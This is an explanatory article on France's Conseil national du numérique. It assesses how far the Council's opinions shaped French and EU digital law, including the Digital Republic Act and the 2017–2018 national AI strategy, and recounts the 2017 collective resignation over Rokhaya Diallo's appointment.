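# The influence of France's Conseil national du numérique on AI policy, and the criticisms made of it

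## What the Council was, and what it could and could not do

The Conseil national du numérique (CNNum, or the Council) was the French government's advisory body on digital matters from 2011 to 2025. Entrepreneurs, researchers, executives and activists sat on it without pay and wrote opinions on subjects including net neutrality, online platforms, health, encryption and artificial intelligence. In September 2025 the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum) replaced it.

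The Council could not make rules, fine anyone or hold up a bill. By contrast, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which Parliament created by statute, can punish companies. The Council was created by decree, which the government can adopt and rewrite without a vote in Parliament. Governments rewrote the decree in December 2012 and December 2017, each time changing who sat on the Council and on what terms.

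### The three decrees

The plan for the Council came from Pierre Kosciusko-Morizet, the founder of the online marketplace PriceMinister. In *Rapport relatif à la création du Conseil national du numérique* (2011), a report to Éric Besson, the minister for industry, energy and the digital economy, he recommended an open assembly of elected rather than appointed members, including members of Parliament.

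The government chose a narrower body. Besson took the founding decree to cabinet, and the Présidence de la République's *Conseil des ministres du 27 avril 2011* (2011) lists the Council's two jobs: giving opinions on draft laws and regulations when the government asked for them, and making recommendations for developing the digital economy. Under the founding decree, dated 29 April 2011, the President of the Republic appointed eighteen members, also by decree, for two-year terms. They came from equipment makers, telecoms operators, software publishers, online retailers and social networks.

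The Council's membership drew immediate objections. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, published *French Digital Council with no representative from Internet users* in 2011. A deputy warned in a written question to the Assemblée nationale that a membership drawn only from digital companies could create conflicts of interest. In *Question écrite n° 109337*, the Socialist deputy Christian Eckert asked why the government had set aside the advice it had commissioned. The government did not answer until February 2012. It said that the Council's purpose was above all to promote an industry, that consumer and family associations had other bodies in which to speak, and that the membership could change when the first terms ran out.

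After François Hollande won the presidency in 2012, his government issued a new decree on the Council, *Décret no 2012-1400 du 13 décembre 2012* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2012). The Council's remit now covered the effects of digital technology on society as well as on the economy. The President appointed its thirty members, half of them women, for renewable three-year terms from names that the minister for the digital economy put forward. Two deputies, two senators and five people active in local digital projects joined them only to adopt the yearly work programme. The ministry supplied the secretariat and paid the running costs.

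The third decree, issued under Emmanuel Macron on 8 December 2017, kept the thirty seats and split them into three groups of ten, for business, academia and people involved in digital development or affected by it. It placed the Council with the digital minister and cut the term to two years, again renewable. The Prime Minister, rather than the President, now appointed the members, on the digital minister's proposal (Conseil national du numérique, *Nouvellement constitué, le collège du CNNum se réunit en plénière*, 2018). In practice the minister's proposal seems to have been decisive. Two of the Council's activity reports, for 2018 and for 2018–2020, describe the members as the secretary of state's appointees, without mentioning the Prime Minister's role. A law of August 2018 then added two deputies and two senators as full members, which brought the college to thirty-four.

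The order of the Council's tasks also changed. In 2012 its first task was to issue and publish independent opinions. In 2017 independent opinions came third, after informing and advising the government and helping to form France's positions in Europe and abroad.

The presidency changed hands often:

| President | In office |
|---|---|
| Gilles Babinet | April 2011 to 2012 |
| Patrick Bertrand | 2012 |
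| Benoît Thieulin | January 2013 to early 2016 |
| Mounir Mahjoubi | 2 February 2016 to 17 January 2017 |
| Guy Mamou-Mani, Sophie Pène and Amal Taleb, as vice-presidents | 20 January to 4 October 2017 (Pène left in July) |
| Marie Ekeland | 11 to 19 December 2017 |
| Salwa Toko | May 2018 to 2020 |
| Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles and Gilles Babinet, as co-presidents | from February 2021 |

Mahjoubi stopped chairing the Council to work on Macron's campaign and became digital minister in May 2017. As minister, he proposed the Council's next two colleges, the first of which took office less than a year after he left the chair. Ekeland chaired that college for eight days before it resigned collectively, and the Council then had no members for five months.

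### From referral to publication

The Council could take up a subject in two ways, both set out in the rules of procedure it adopted in October 2018 (Conseil national du numérique, 2018). The Prime Minister or the digital minister, alone or together with other ministers, could send it a question (a referral, or *saisine*), which it could refuse if it lacked the means to answer. A majority of its members could also vote to take up a subject on their own initiative (a self-referral, or *autosaisine*). Most of its work came from referrals. The Council's *Bilan de mandature 2018*, which covers the term from 2018 to 2020, lists nine working groups on referrals and four positions that began as self-referrals.

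A working group then took over the subject. The rules required at least two members and one person from the general secretariat, the Council's small paid staff. A group usually had between five and fifteen members, one of whom led it. Before the members settled the scope of the question, the secretariat's rapporteurs searched the literature, compared foreign practice and mapped the controversies. Afterwards they helped to write the text. The members had jobs elsewhere and probably could not have done all this work themselves.

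The Council then held hearings, and often workshops open to companies, associations and officials. For its 2017 inquiry into trust in online platforms, the Conseil national du numérique (2018) counted 100 hearings in France and abroad, including with European Commission officials, Harvard researchers and a reporter from the American newsroom ProPublica.

The draft went to the monthly plenary. Half the members made a quorum, a majority of the votes cast was enough to adopt a text, and nobody could vote by proxy. Five or more members who disagreed could publish their view on the same footing as the adopted decision if the bureau (the president, the vice-presidents and the secretary general) consented. The rules allowed one to three months for an opinion and up to six for recommendations, but ministers sometimes allowed less time. The Council received a referral on a draft decree under the 2004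 law on the digital economy on 12 June 2011 and had to deliver its opinion by 17 June (Conseil national du numérique, 2011).

The procedure ended when the Council published its text, along with the referral, the documents it had used and the hearings it had held.

The government had no duty to consult the Council. Under the 2012 decree it "may" consult the Council on any draft law or regulation in the digital field, and the 2017 rules kept the same verb. In December 2013 the conservative deputy Lionel Tardy pointed out in *Question écrite n° 44981* that the government had not consulted the Council on a military planning bill or a consumer bill, although both had direct consequences for the internet. On a third text, a bill on prostitution with a clause affecting the internet, the Council had to take up the matter on its own initiative less than a week before the Assembly debated it. Tardy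 wanted ministers to send the Council every text that might affect the digital economy, even if the Council then gave no opinion.

The government took almost three years to refuse Tardy's request. It replied in October 2016 that systematic consultation would complicate lawmaking, require a better-resourced Council and mostly duplicate the work of other bodies. It also preferred the Council to work on policy proposals rather than the detail of bills. The point about duplication has some force, since the Conseil d'État already examines every government bill and the CNIL advises on those that touch personal data. The point about resources is weaker, because the government decided what resources the Council had. The government also did not address the more modest half of the request, which was to forward texts to the Council. This would have taken little effort and spared the Council from discovering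 bills days before a vote.

No minister had to respond to the Council's opinions. The 2012 decree required the Council to send a yearly activity report to the President, the Prime Minister and the minister, but none of its nine articles required a reply. The 2018 rules of procedure, which follow the 2017 decree closely, contain no duty to reply either. In *Question écrite n° 65376*, Tardy listed several opinions that he thought the government had ignored and asked whether it meant to keep the Council. He waited from September 2014 to December 2016 for an answer, which praised the Council's "fundamental role" but did not discuss the opinions he had listed.

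### Staff and money

The Council was small. In 2017 it had a secretariat of eleven and a budget of €86,953. The Conseil national du numérique (2019) reported a staff of nine at the end of 2018, including three interns, and an operating budget of €95,208. By October 2020 the staff was back to eleven, plus two interns and a rapporteur on a work-study contract. The report on the 2018–2020 term gives an operating budget allocation of €106,798 for 2019.

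These sums cannot include salaries, because the 2017 budget comes to less than €8,000 for each of the eleven people. Under the 2012 decree, the ministry lent the Council its staff and separately paid its running costs out of the ministry's own budget. By 2019, the general secretariat of the economic and financial ministries was setting the Council's allocation. The Council's real cost was therefore several times the published figure, and nearly all of it depended on posts that others controlled. A minister could have restrained the Council by withholding staff, without issuing a new decree.

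Yann Bonnet, then the Council's secretary general, conceded in *Transformation numérique* (2017) that the Council had neither the means nor the legitimacy to sustain a national digital strategy over the long term. He thought that job belonged to the state.

### How independent it was

The Council was formally independent in forming its opinions, but its rules give reason to doubt that it was independent in practice. A minister proposed the members, housed the body and supplied its staff. Terms were short and renewable, so members who wanted a second one had reason to avoid offending the government. Members owed a duty of reserve about their debates and needed the bureau's approval to speak publicly as members, except when presenting work they had taken part in. People also moved between the Council and ministers' offices. Mahjoubi was one example, and another was the vice-president, Godefroy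 Beauvallet, who resigned in January 2017 to run the private office of the secretary of state for industry. When Ekeland resigned, she said that the way the government appointed and ran the Council could not guarantee its independence.

The Council's defenders pointed out that the decrees did leave it free to publish and to choose its subjects. Bonnet described it as "a public lobby for those who have none", meaning citizens, small firms and start-ups without the time or money to lobby the authorities themselves. The Council used these freedoms against the governments that appointed it. In 2017 it wrote to the interior minister about encryption and about the TES file, the central database behind French passports and identity cards. It also called for renegotiating the Privacy Shield, the agreement that then governed transfers of personal data from the European Union to the United States.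 In 2019 it took up, unasked, a bill against online hate from the President's own party and opposed it, although a minister of the same majority had appointed its members less than a year earlier.

The Council's defenders have the stronger case on its freedom to speak, because its members criticised ministers even though ministers had chosen them. But that freedom did not make anyone listen, and the Council remained insecure because it depended on a minister for its staff and its next set of members.

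### Telling influence from coincidence

The government had no duty to consult the Council or reply to it, so the Council's influence left few traces in official records. The Council's own account of its successes therefore needs checking.

The firmest evidence of influence is acknowledged adoption, where the Council is credited by the government or in the legal text. In its 2016 reply to Tardy, for example, the government said it had followed many proposals from the Council's 2015 report, *Ambition numérique*, in drafting the Digital Republic bill, which became the 2016 law on open data, platforms and algorithmic decisions by public bodies. Ministers have their own reasons for flattering an advisory body, so even this kind of credit is worth checking against the final law.

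More often, a policy matches what the Council wanted, but nobody can show why. In its report on 2018–2020, the Council observed that a Senate inquiry into the environmental footprint of digital technology had made 25 recommendations, and that a large majority of them repeated what Council members had proposed at a hearing. The senators may have taken these from the Council, but they also heard the main players in the sector, in France and abroad, some of whom may well have asked for the same things. Without an acknowledgement from the senators, the overlap shows only that the two bodies agreed.

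The government also rejected or ignored some of the Council's advice. This is the easiest finding to establish, because it only requires comparing the opinion with the final text. The comparison can still mislead a little, because a government that rejects an idea may return to it a few years later under another name.

Finally, the Council's staff shaped policy without an opinion from the college. The Council lent ten people from its secretariat to the 2017–2018 mission on artificial intelligence led by Cédric Villani, a deputy and mathematician, and they helped write the report that prepared France's first national AI strategy. This gave the secretariat influence, possibly a good deal of it, but the Council's members never voted on the report.

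## French and European digital law: opinions followed and opinions ignored

In his September 2014 written question on the Council's future, Tardy reviewed four of its opinions on recent bills. He thought lawmakers had broadly followed one and ignored three.

| Bill | Date of the opinion | Outcome, according to Tardy |
|---|---|---|
| Fight against prostitution | 22 November 2013 | Broadly followed |
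| Military planning | 6 December 2013 | Not followed |
| Equality between women and men | 17 December 2013 | Not followed |
| Fight against terrorism (article 9) | 2014 | Not followed |

The bills had little in common except their clauses on the internet. Most of those clauses raised the question of how far officials or website hosts could act against content, or collect data, without going to a judge.

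In December 2016 the government answered the complaint about ignored opinions by pointing instead to *Ambition numérique*, a report that the Prime Minister had ordered. The proposals it said it had followed included people's control over their data, the fairness of platforms, net neutrality and wider access to digital services. The report is still the best evidence of the Council's influence, and it is detailed enough to check against the law.

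### A report made alongside the bill

Prime Minister Manuel Valls sent the Council the referral on 4 September 2014, asking for a national consultation, followed by recommendations for a digital bill and a wider strategy. At the launch a month later, he told the members to jostle the government and to be more than "itching powder". The Council reprinted the remark in its *Rapport d'activité du Conseil national du numérique 2015* (2016).

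The consultation ran until February 2015 through a website, public days in Lille, Strasbourg, Bordeaux and Nantes, and about 70 local workshops. CNNum's *Ambition numérique* (2015) reports 17,678 contributions from 2,300 contributors. Of these contributions, 13,759 were votes and only 1,435 were proposals. People with a professional interest in the subject took part most.

Where contributors disagreed, the members settled the matter themselves rather than simply adding up the votes, and they warned readers that the recommendations were their own. They adopted the text on 3 April 2015 and gave the Prime Minister 70 recommendations on 18 June. Throughout the consultation, they met weekly with the offices of the Prime Minister and of two secretaries of state, Axelle Lemaire (digital affairs) and Thierry Mandon (state reform), according to CNNum's *Remise du rapport ambition numérique* (2015).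 The meetings were meant to keep the consultation in step with the drafting of the bill.

The Council never had this kind of access when it wrote an ordinary opinion in a few weeks on a finished text. But the meetings also make its influence harder to isolate, because an idea that appears in both the report and the bill could have come from either the Council or the people it met.

The Council's most developed proposals concerned online platforms, which it defined as intermediaries that organise and rank content, goods or services mostly supplied by others. It wanted a general duty of fairness (*loyauté*), under which a platform should provide its service in good faith and not turn it against its users' interests. Every platform would have to explain in plain language the main principles its algorithms used to rank or personalise results. It would also have to separate paid suggestions from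 ordinary ones and say when it was promoting its own services.

The Council argued for these rules on the grounds that an algorithm can be biased even when no person intervenes while it runs. Its designers may have favoured their own company's products, or the data may contain a bias that nobody noticed. A program can also infer someone's religion or family situation from their purchases and searches. A company could then comply with the letter of discrimination law while defeating its purpose.

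The Council wanted stricter rules on how platforms deal with other businesses, but only for the most powerful platforms. These platforms would have to give notice before major changes to prices, ranking criteria or access to their programming interfaces, and could not discriminate in rankings without a legitimate reason. The Council rejected a fixed threshold for identifying them, since it would soon be out of date. Regulators would instead consider several signs together, such as audience, repeated breaches of data protection rules and the power to shut out competitors.

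To enforce all this, it proposed a European agency that would rate platforms' fairness with the help of user reports, and a corps of algorithm experts whom regulators could call on.

### What reached the Digital Republic Act

The government put its draft bill online for three weeks in autumn 2015. More than 20,000 people took part, and the Council posted amendments. On 6 October the government also formally asked the Council for its opinion on the bill. The resulting opinion, CNNum's *Avis n°2015-3 relatif au projet de loi pour une République numérique* (2015), is useful evidence because the members at least sometimes distinguished their own ideas from other people's.

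| Proposal | What the Act of October 2016 did | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms explain their rankings and disclose paid influence | Adopted for consumers (article 49) | The Council and the Conseil d'État |
| Fairness towards business users | Left out | The Council |
| European agency to rate platforms | Replaced by published good practices and comparisons by the authorities (article 50) | The ministry's milder version of a Council idea |
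| Portability of personal data in open formats | Adopted for consumers (article 48) | The draft EU data protection regulation, the Council and the public consultation |
| Explanation of public bodies' algorithmic decisions | Adopted (article 4) | The ministry, with additions by Parliament |
| Text and data mining for research | Adopted with limits (article 38) | Parliament, after the Council and others had asked |
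| Legal status for the "informational commons" | Withdrawn before the bill reached Parliament | The Council and contributors to the consultation |

The Council shares the credit for the principle of platform fairness with the Conseil d'État. CNNum's *Neutralité des plateformes* (2014), published in May, already proposed agencies to rate platforms' fairness. The Conseil d'État did not present its own study of digital technology and fundamental rights until 9 September, the date on its *Dossier de presse* (2014). Yet CNNum's *Loyauté des plateformes* (2015), a briefing note on the bill, described the fairness principle as an echo of the Conseil d'État's recommendations.

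Ministers credited different bodies depending on the question they were asked. In a parliamentary reply from autumn 2014, the government traced the idea of fairness for platforms and algorithms to the Conseil d'État's study. After the Act passed, it linked article 49 to the same study in another reply, also published by the Assemblée nationale. When Tardy asked about the Council, the government credited the Council. The Conseil d'État's support probably made fairness easier for government lawyers to accept, but the Council's proposals were earlier and more practical.

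The Act's most direct rule on algorithms is the duty to explain administrative decisions, and CNNum's claim to credit for it seems weak. Under article 4, a public body that uses an algorithm to reach a decision about a person must say so in the decision. If the person asks, it must also communicate the algorithm's rules and the main features of how it was applied, with exceptions for matters such as national defence and public security. CNNum welcomed the clause, citing the system that allocated university places to school-leavers. But its members presented the clause as the government's wish, while they claimed other parts of the bill as their own recommendations. Their main proposals on algorithms had concerned platforms. They also described the clause only as a right to ask for the rules, so Parliament probably added the duty to disclose that an algorithm was used.

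Portability is the right to take one's data from one service to another. It was already in the draft data protection regulation, and *Ambition numérique* asked European legislators to preserve it as the European Parliament had adopted it in 2014. The Council also asked for complete exports, at no extra charge, in open and machine-readable formats. The bill gained the requirement for open formats during the online consultation, and the Council credited the consultation for it. The Council deserves some of the credit too, since it had published the same demand in June and then took part in the consultation. It also claimed credit for the delay that gave companies time to prepare.

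Text and data mining is perhaps the clearest case in which the Council asked for a missing provision and got it. The bill of November 2015 had no copyright exception for researchers who wanted to analyse large collections of articles by computer. The Council asked for one, and the Assemblée nationale added it in January 2016. Others wanted it too, but the order of events is consistent with the Council having had some influence.

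The Council lost on several proposals that went against powerful interests. It wanted penalties set as a percentage of turnover for unfair platforms, rules protecting businesses that depended on platforms, and a right for users to switch off personalisation. The Act contained none of these. After the culture ministry objected, the Prime Minister's office withdrew the provision on the informational commons, which would have protected works and information that belong to everyone against false claims of ownership. Two proposals to give free software priority in public bodies won 2,321 and 2,540 votes in the consultation, but Parliament only told public bodies to encourage its use.

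Parliament did not adopt even a one-word change that the Council proposed to the rule on platforms' information. The Council wanted this information to be "fair, clear and understandable" instead of "fair, clear and transparent", arguing that "transparent" added nothing to "clear" and might help companies evade the rule.

In 2020 the government created PEReN, a team of specialists who help regulators and ministries examine platforms and their algorithms. It resembles the corps of algorithm experts that the Council had proposed five years earlier, though by then many regulators had also found that they lacked technical staff.

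The government's reply to Tardy was fair, if somewhat generous, about the Digital Republic Act. The Council helped decide what the law would cover and shaped several of its consumer rights. It had much less success when its proposals threatened platforms' business models or copyright holders.

### The Avia bill

The Council had no such partnership with ministers on the online hate speech bill of 2019–2020, known as the Avia bill after the deputy Laetitia Avia. The bill would have required large platforms to remove manifestly hateful content within 24 hours of a report. The Council stated its objections without being asked in March 2019, early in the debate.

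Its main objection was that the bill gave private companies a task that belonged to judges. The members also questioned Parliament's haste, since a government mission on regulating social networks was about to report. They wanted better digital education, and more resources for the courts so that victims could get quicker decisions.

In July 2019 the Council, lawyers, human rights campaigners and internet associations said in an open letter that the bill did not define the targeted content well enough. In a second joint letter, in January 2020, the signatories warned that a 24-hour deadline would encourage platforms to remove too much and would strengthen the largest companies, because others would come to rely on their moderation tools. Some of the Council's members thought the bill might breach both the constitution and European law.

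Parliament passed the Avia law anyway in May 2020. On 18 June the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French laws, struck down the law's central duties. According to the Conseil national du numérique's summary, the judges had two main objections. For terrorist content and child sexual abuse material, officials alone would have decided what was illegal, and platforms would have had to comply before they could get a court ruling. For content reported by users, platforms would have had an incentive to remove anything contested, including lawful speech.

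The decision supports the Council's advice on almost every point, but it does not show that the advice had any effect. The Council had addressed its advice to Parliament, which did not follow it. Senators brought the case to court, and the judges had their own case law on freedom of expression. The European Commission, the national bar council and the Ligue des droits de l'homme had also raised objections.

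The Council had tried a more direct route in 2015, with less success, when it took up the Intelligence bill unasked. It objected above all to automated tools that would search telecoms traffic for suspicious behaviour, a practice it considered close to mass surveillance. Researchers doubted the tools would work, because they would flag too many innocent people. The Council published its concerns in March and later wrote a note to the constitutional judges, according to CNNum. Parliament kept the tools in the law and the judges let them stand.

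### Data that crosses borders

The best example of the Council's influence in Europe dates from 2017. In January, the European Commission announced plans for a "European data economy". It was worried about national rules that forced companies to store data inside a country. In April, the Council published an opinion on its own initiative, arguing that borders were a minor obstacle and that the greater problem was companies keeping hold of data and making it hard for customers to leave.

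The opinion proposed a right to port non-personal data, which would let any person or company recover the data generated by their use of a service and move it easily to another provider. It also rejected ownership rights over data and called for a revision of the 1996 database directive, which lets the maker of a database restrict its reuse.

Members and staff of the Conseil national du numérique presented these ideas in Brussels to member states, the European Parliament and the Commission. In its report on 2017, the council claimed that French representatives and the BJDW, its German counterpart, had taken up the council's position.

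This claim has some independent support. The Assemblée nationale's *Résolution européenne sur le marché unique du numérique* (2017), adopted at the end of that year, calls in its eleventh point for the same right in nearly the same words. It would let "any individual or company" recover the data generated by use of a service and transfer it easily to other providers. The deputies added one exception, for data that the service had enriched. They did not name the Council, but the wording is so close that they most likely borrowed it, directly or through an intermediary. This is good evidence that the Council influenced a French position, although the resolution was not binding.

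The European law that followed did not adopt the Council's position. The regulation of November 2018 on the free flow of non-personal data banned most national rules on where data must be stored, a problem the Council had considered marginal. The Council had asked for a right to portability, but the regulation only required the Commission to encourage the industry to write self-regulatory codes of conduct on how business customers could change provider.

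The Data Act of December 2023 came much closer:

| The Council's proposal in 2017 | Regulation of 2018 | Data Act of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Right for people and companies to recover non-personal data | No right, only voluntary codes | Yes, for data from connected products |
| Easy transfer to another provider | Voluntary codes | Binding rules on changing cloud provider |
| Applies to any service | No | No, mainly connected products and cloud services |
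| Weaker database rights | No change | Makers of connected products cannot use the special database right to block access |

To its credit, the Council identified the problem six years before the Data Act. But by 2023 the Commission had held its own consultations, cloud customers had complained for years about the cost of leaving, and the voluntary codes had disappointed. Nothing in the record connects the Act to the Council's opinion, so the Council seems more to have anticipated the law than influenced it.

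### European rules on platforms

The Council made a similar claim about platforms, writing in its report on 2015 that its proposals had fed the Commission's work. In October 2017 it opened another consultation to inform France's position in Europe (CNNum, *Lancement de la consultation sur la confiance à l'ère des plateformes numériques*, 2017). President Macron had already proposed a European initiative on platform transparency at a summit in Tallinn, so the Council was at least partly following his lead.

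Several of the Council's ideas ended up in EU law. A 2019 regulation requires online marketplaces and similar services to notify business users of changes to their terms and to disclose the main criteria behind their rankings. The French Parliament had left business users out of the French Act despite the Council's objections. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 goes further and forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own services in rankings. The Digital Services Act, from the same year, requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that do not depend on profiling, much like the off switch the Council had wanted in 2015. Both 2022 acts cap fines at a share of turnover.

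The differences between the Council's proposals and EU law make it less likely that the law derived directly from them. The Council wanted only the most powerful platforms to have stricter duties towards businesses, but the 2019 regulation covers small ones too. The Council also distrusted numerical thresholds, which the Digital Markets Act relies on heavily. Its most distinctive proposal, the European rating agency, was never created. In 2017 the Council offered its work on assessing fairness as a starting point for the European digital trust agency in Macron's programme, but the EU did not create that agency either.

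The French government argued for platform regulation in Brussels and took some of its ideas from the Council. But when ministers promised in autumn 2014 to take the fairness principle to the new Commission, they cited a study by the Conseil d'État, not one by the Council. The Council may therefore have influenced EU platform law, but this is unproven, and any influence was indirect.

### Whether it helped to be asked

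The Council's advice was generally more effective when the government had requested it. The referrals behind *Ambition numérique* and the Digital Republic opinion led to real changes in the law. The Council did not persuade Parliament when it acted on its own initiative on military planning, intelligence and online hate.

But the subjects also differed. The successful referrals mostly concerned consumer rights and open data, while the failures concerned security and illegal content, where ministers were under pressure to look firm. Two exceptions suggest that an opinion could succeed without a referral. The one opinion that Tardy counted as broadly followed, on the prostitution bill, was a self-referral, and so was the data opinion whose wording reached the deputies' resolution. A referral did not guarantee success either, as the fate of the informational commons shows.

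A fairer comparison would need an opinion that ministers requested on a security bill and that opposed their position. Tardy's list cannot provide one because he did not record whether the government had requested the opinions on the equality and anti-terrorism bills. On the available evidence, a referral probably helped mainly because it meant a minister already wanted to legislate and was open to outside ideas.

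## The AI strategy of 2017–2018 and the resignation of the Council

The Council's main work on AI also began with a request from ministers. In January 2017, in the last months of François Hollande's presidency, the government launched FranceIA, a project for AI experts to help write a national strategy by March. The secretaries of state for digital affairs and for higher education and research asked the Council to study AI's effects on the economy and society. The Council did the study with France Stratégie, a policy research body under the Prime Minister. They delivered it on 21 March, the day FranceIA published its full report.

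### The FranceIA study and the argument about jobs

Rand Hindi, a Council member and the founder of the AI start-up Snips, led the working group with Lionel Janin of France Stratégie. Three of its four rapporteurs, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin, worked in the Council's secretariat.

Public debate about AI was then largely about mass unemployment. Much of the alarm came from an estimate by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Hindi, Janin and colleagues (2017) argued in *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l’intelligence artificielle* that this estimate was better read as a rough measure of how much work would change. They cited studies by the OECD, France Stratégie and an official advisory council on employment, which all put the share of jobs machines could take over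 at around 10%. Nearly half of jobs would change, because machines would do some of the tasks and people the rest.

The group doubted that even the 10% of jobs would all disappear, because an employer needs a financial reason to automate a job as well as the technology. Higher productivity could also help exports, leave households with more to spend and create markets for new products. The group noted that Germany had more robots than France and more industrial workers. It also cited a 2016 contest in detecting the spread of cancer, in which AI alone had an error rate of 7.5%, people alone 3.5%, and people working with AI 0.5%.

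These examples prove little, because Germany has a large industrial workforce for many reasons besides robots, and one medical contest is a poor guide to work in offices and factories. The 10% figure also depended on what software could do in 2016. The group described AI as capable only of very specific tasks, which is not true of the general-purpose language models of the 2020s. It admitted that nobody knew how fast the technology would advance, and that its short deadline had allowed only a first look.

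The group was more worried about working conditions. It feared that AI could reduce skilled workers to carrying out a machine's instructions, and it wanted people to keep the power to take back control. In its view, an organisation should ask before automating a task whether the technology was good enough, whether society would accept the change, and whether the task needed broad thinking, emotional intelligence or complex manual work.

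The study ended with seven recommendations. The first was a national consultation on AI and employment, with unions, regions and the public employment service. Another was to rethink lifelong training, including the balance between time spent working and time spent learning. Four concerned data and its use by companies. The group reasoned that the best machine-learning software was already free to use, so the companies with the most data and computing power would have the advantage. These were mostly American and Asian platforms, and French firms could come to depend on them.

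The group's legal experts saw no pressing need to change the law. They wanted legislators, preferably European ones, to let the technology mature first. Their position was much more cautious than the Council's position on platforms two years earlier.

The study had little time to influence anyone, since the government that had ordered it left office eight weeks later. It is also unclear how far the college supported the study. CNNum's *Rapport d'activité 2017* (2018) lists it under "other contributions" and mentions no vote by the members.

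### The Villani mission and its authors

The new government wanted its own AI strategy. On 8 September 2017, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Cédric Villani six months to propose how France and Europe could lead in AI, where the state should use it first, and how to handle its effects on work and the ethical questions it raised.

According to the report by Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues, the mission's core team had six members besides Villani. Marc Schoenauer came from Inria, the national computer science institute, and Bertrand Rondepierre from the defence procurement agency. The other four were Council staff: the secretary general, Yann Bonnet, and the three rapporteurs who had worked on the FranceIA study. Six of their colleagues also helped, so the mission took up almost the whole secretariat.

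The team held more than 400 hearings, compared policies in 15 countries and ran an online consultation with 1,639 participants. Villani presented the report on 29 March 2018 at the Collège de France, where President Macron closed the day by announcing the national AI strategy.

Several of the recommendations led to new institutions, though not always quickly:

| Recommendation | What followed | Probable origin |
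|---|---|---|
| A network of AI research institutes | Four institutes, chosen in 2019 | Villani, Schoenauer and other researchers |
| Wider access to health data | The Health Data Hub, set up in 2019 | Health officials and researchers, the Council's staff and France Stratégie |
| A national ethics committee for digital technology and AI | A pilot committee in 2019, then a permanent one | Several bodies, including Parliament's science office |
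| A public laboratory on changes in work | LaborIA, a research programme of the labour ministry and Inria, from 2021 | Probably the FranceIA study |

Villani wanted the research institutes to be "free zones" for AI, with better pay, less paperwork and easier movement between universities and companies. The government chose Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse to host the institutes. The Council can claim little credit for this proposal, because none of the seven recommendations in the FranceIA study concerned research institutes.

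The Council's staff probably had more to do with the proposals on data. CNNum's *Rapport d’activité 2018* (2019) summarised Villani's position as being that data was perhaps even more important than algorithms, which Hindi's group had argued a year earlier. The press release on the earlier study, France Stratégie's *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2017), already listed health databases among France's strengths. But France had decided in 2016, before either study, to combine its main health databases, and health researchers had their own reasons for wanting access. The Health Data Hub then chose Microsoft to store its data, the kind of dependence on foreign platforms that Hindi's group had warned about, and the choice led to years of legal challenges.

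The ethics committee took longest to set up. Villani imagined a body that would lead public debate and whose opinions could become standards for industry. Parliament's office for science and technology had already suggested a national institute for AI ethics in March 2017. The national bioethics committee set up a pilot version in 2019, but the permanent committee, the CCNEN, announced its members only in September 2025, seven and a half years after the report (CCNEN, 2025). They include Célia Zolynski, the law professor who had led the Council's 2017 opinion on data. Committee members are unpaid, like those of the Council.

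Another of Villani's proposals looks much more like one the Council made in 2015, for a corps of algorithm experts for regulators. Villani wanted sworn public experts who could examine an algorithm during a court case or at the request of the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman.

The national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), was much more positive about research than about the rest of the strategy. It found that progress between 2018 and 2022 was less clear in defence, public services and the wider economy. Training and help for the sectors most exposed to AI had barely begun or had not happened, and it warned that this could cause France to fall behind. The Council had worked most on these subjects in the FranceIA study, so the government did best in research, where the Council had the least influence.

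### A Council without leaders

While its staff worked for Villani, the Council was losing its leaders. Mahjoubi and Beauvallet had already left in January 2017, leaving three vice-presidents in charge. After the election, 70 current and former members signed a manifesto asking for a larger role for the Council, especially in Europe.

Members continued to leave under the new government, in which Mahjoubi was now digital minister. Sophie Pène, a vice-president, resigned on 17 July, as did Daniel Kaplan, an ordinary member. Two more members followed in August and September. The last vice-presidents, Guy Mamou-Mani and Amal Taleb, resigned on 4 October, less than a month after the Villani mission began. The Council gave no reasons for these later resignations in its annual report, so they are weak evidence of a quarrel with the government.

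The choice of Marie Ekeland as the next president became public on 19 October. She had co-founded the investment fund Daphni and already sat on the Council. She took office on 11 December with 29 other members, under the new decree. Several of them knew AI well, including the returning member Hindi, the machine-learning researcher Michèle Sebag and the head of Inria, Antoine Petit. They could have examined Villani's work before he finished it, but the college lasted only eight days.

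### The dispute over Rokhaya Diallo

One of the new members was Rokhaya Diallo, a journalist and documentary-maker known for campaigning against racism. She had criticised police checks on young black and Arab men, and described France as institutionally racist. Far-right commentators attacked her appointment on social media, and the conservative party Les Républicains then complained to the government in an open letter. The party objected to her statements on racism and her support for meetings reserved for black women. It also objected to the rapper Axiom, another new member, because of his lyrics.

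Some of Diallo's opponents were on the left, including the former Prime Minister Manuel Valls, according to Mediapart's *France's digital affairs advisory agency members resign in race row*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian. Left-wing critics mostly accused her of dividing citizens by race, against the French tradition of treating everyone alike. The Socialist politician Amine El Khatmi said that calling France structurally racist was like claiming it had a form of apartheid. Others disliked her defence of the Islamic veil, or a 2011 petition she had signed against expressions of support for the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* after an attack on its offices.

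Mahjoubi had approved the list of members himself. Within days he asked for a new one, because he thought Diallo's presence would deprive the Council of the "serenity" it needed, according to the BBC's *Row over French anti-racist lands minister in mess*. He told *Le Figaro* that the row had made everyone forget what the Council was for, as The Citizen's *Black journalist’s sacking sparks race row in France* also reported. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Marie Ekeland claque la porte du Conseil national du numérique* (2017) quotes him as telling *Le Figaro* that the Council had to be close to the government and was "not an opposition force".

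Ekeland resigned on 19 December. She doubted the Council's independence and said the row showed that people in France did not want to hear dissonant voices and did not know how to debate calmly. The Human Rights League called the government's decision "worrying" and argued that the state should respect differing opinions because they inform and enrich public action. Even some of Diallo's opponents agreed that the government was wrong. Élisabeth Lévy of the magazine *Causeur*, who said she agreed with Diallo about nothing, condemned "witch hunts".

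Mahjoubi had a point that ministers rarely listen to advisers they do not trust, but the decree his own government had issued eleven days earlier still gave the Council the task of writing independent opinions. Diallo had been a member for only a few days, and her critics objected to her statements about race and religion, not to any advice she had given on digital policy. By giving way to them, the government showed that a member could lose a seat over public statements made before joining.

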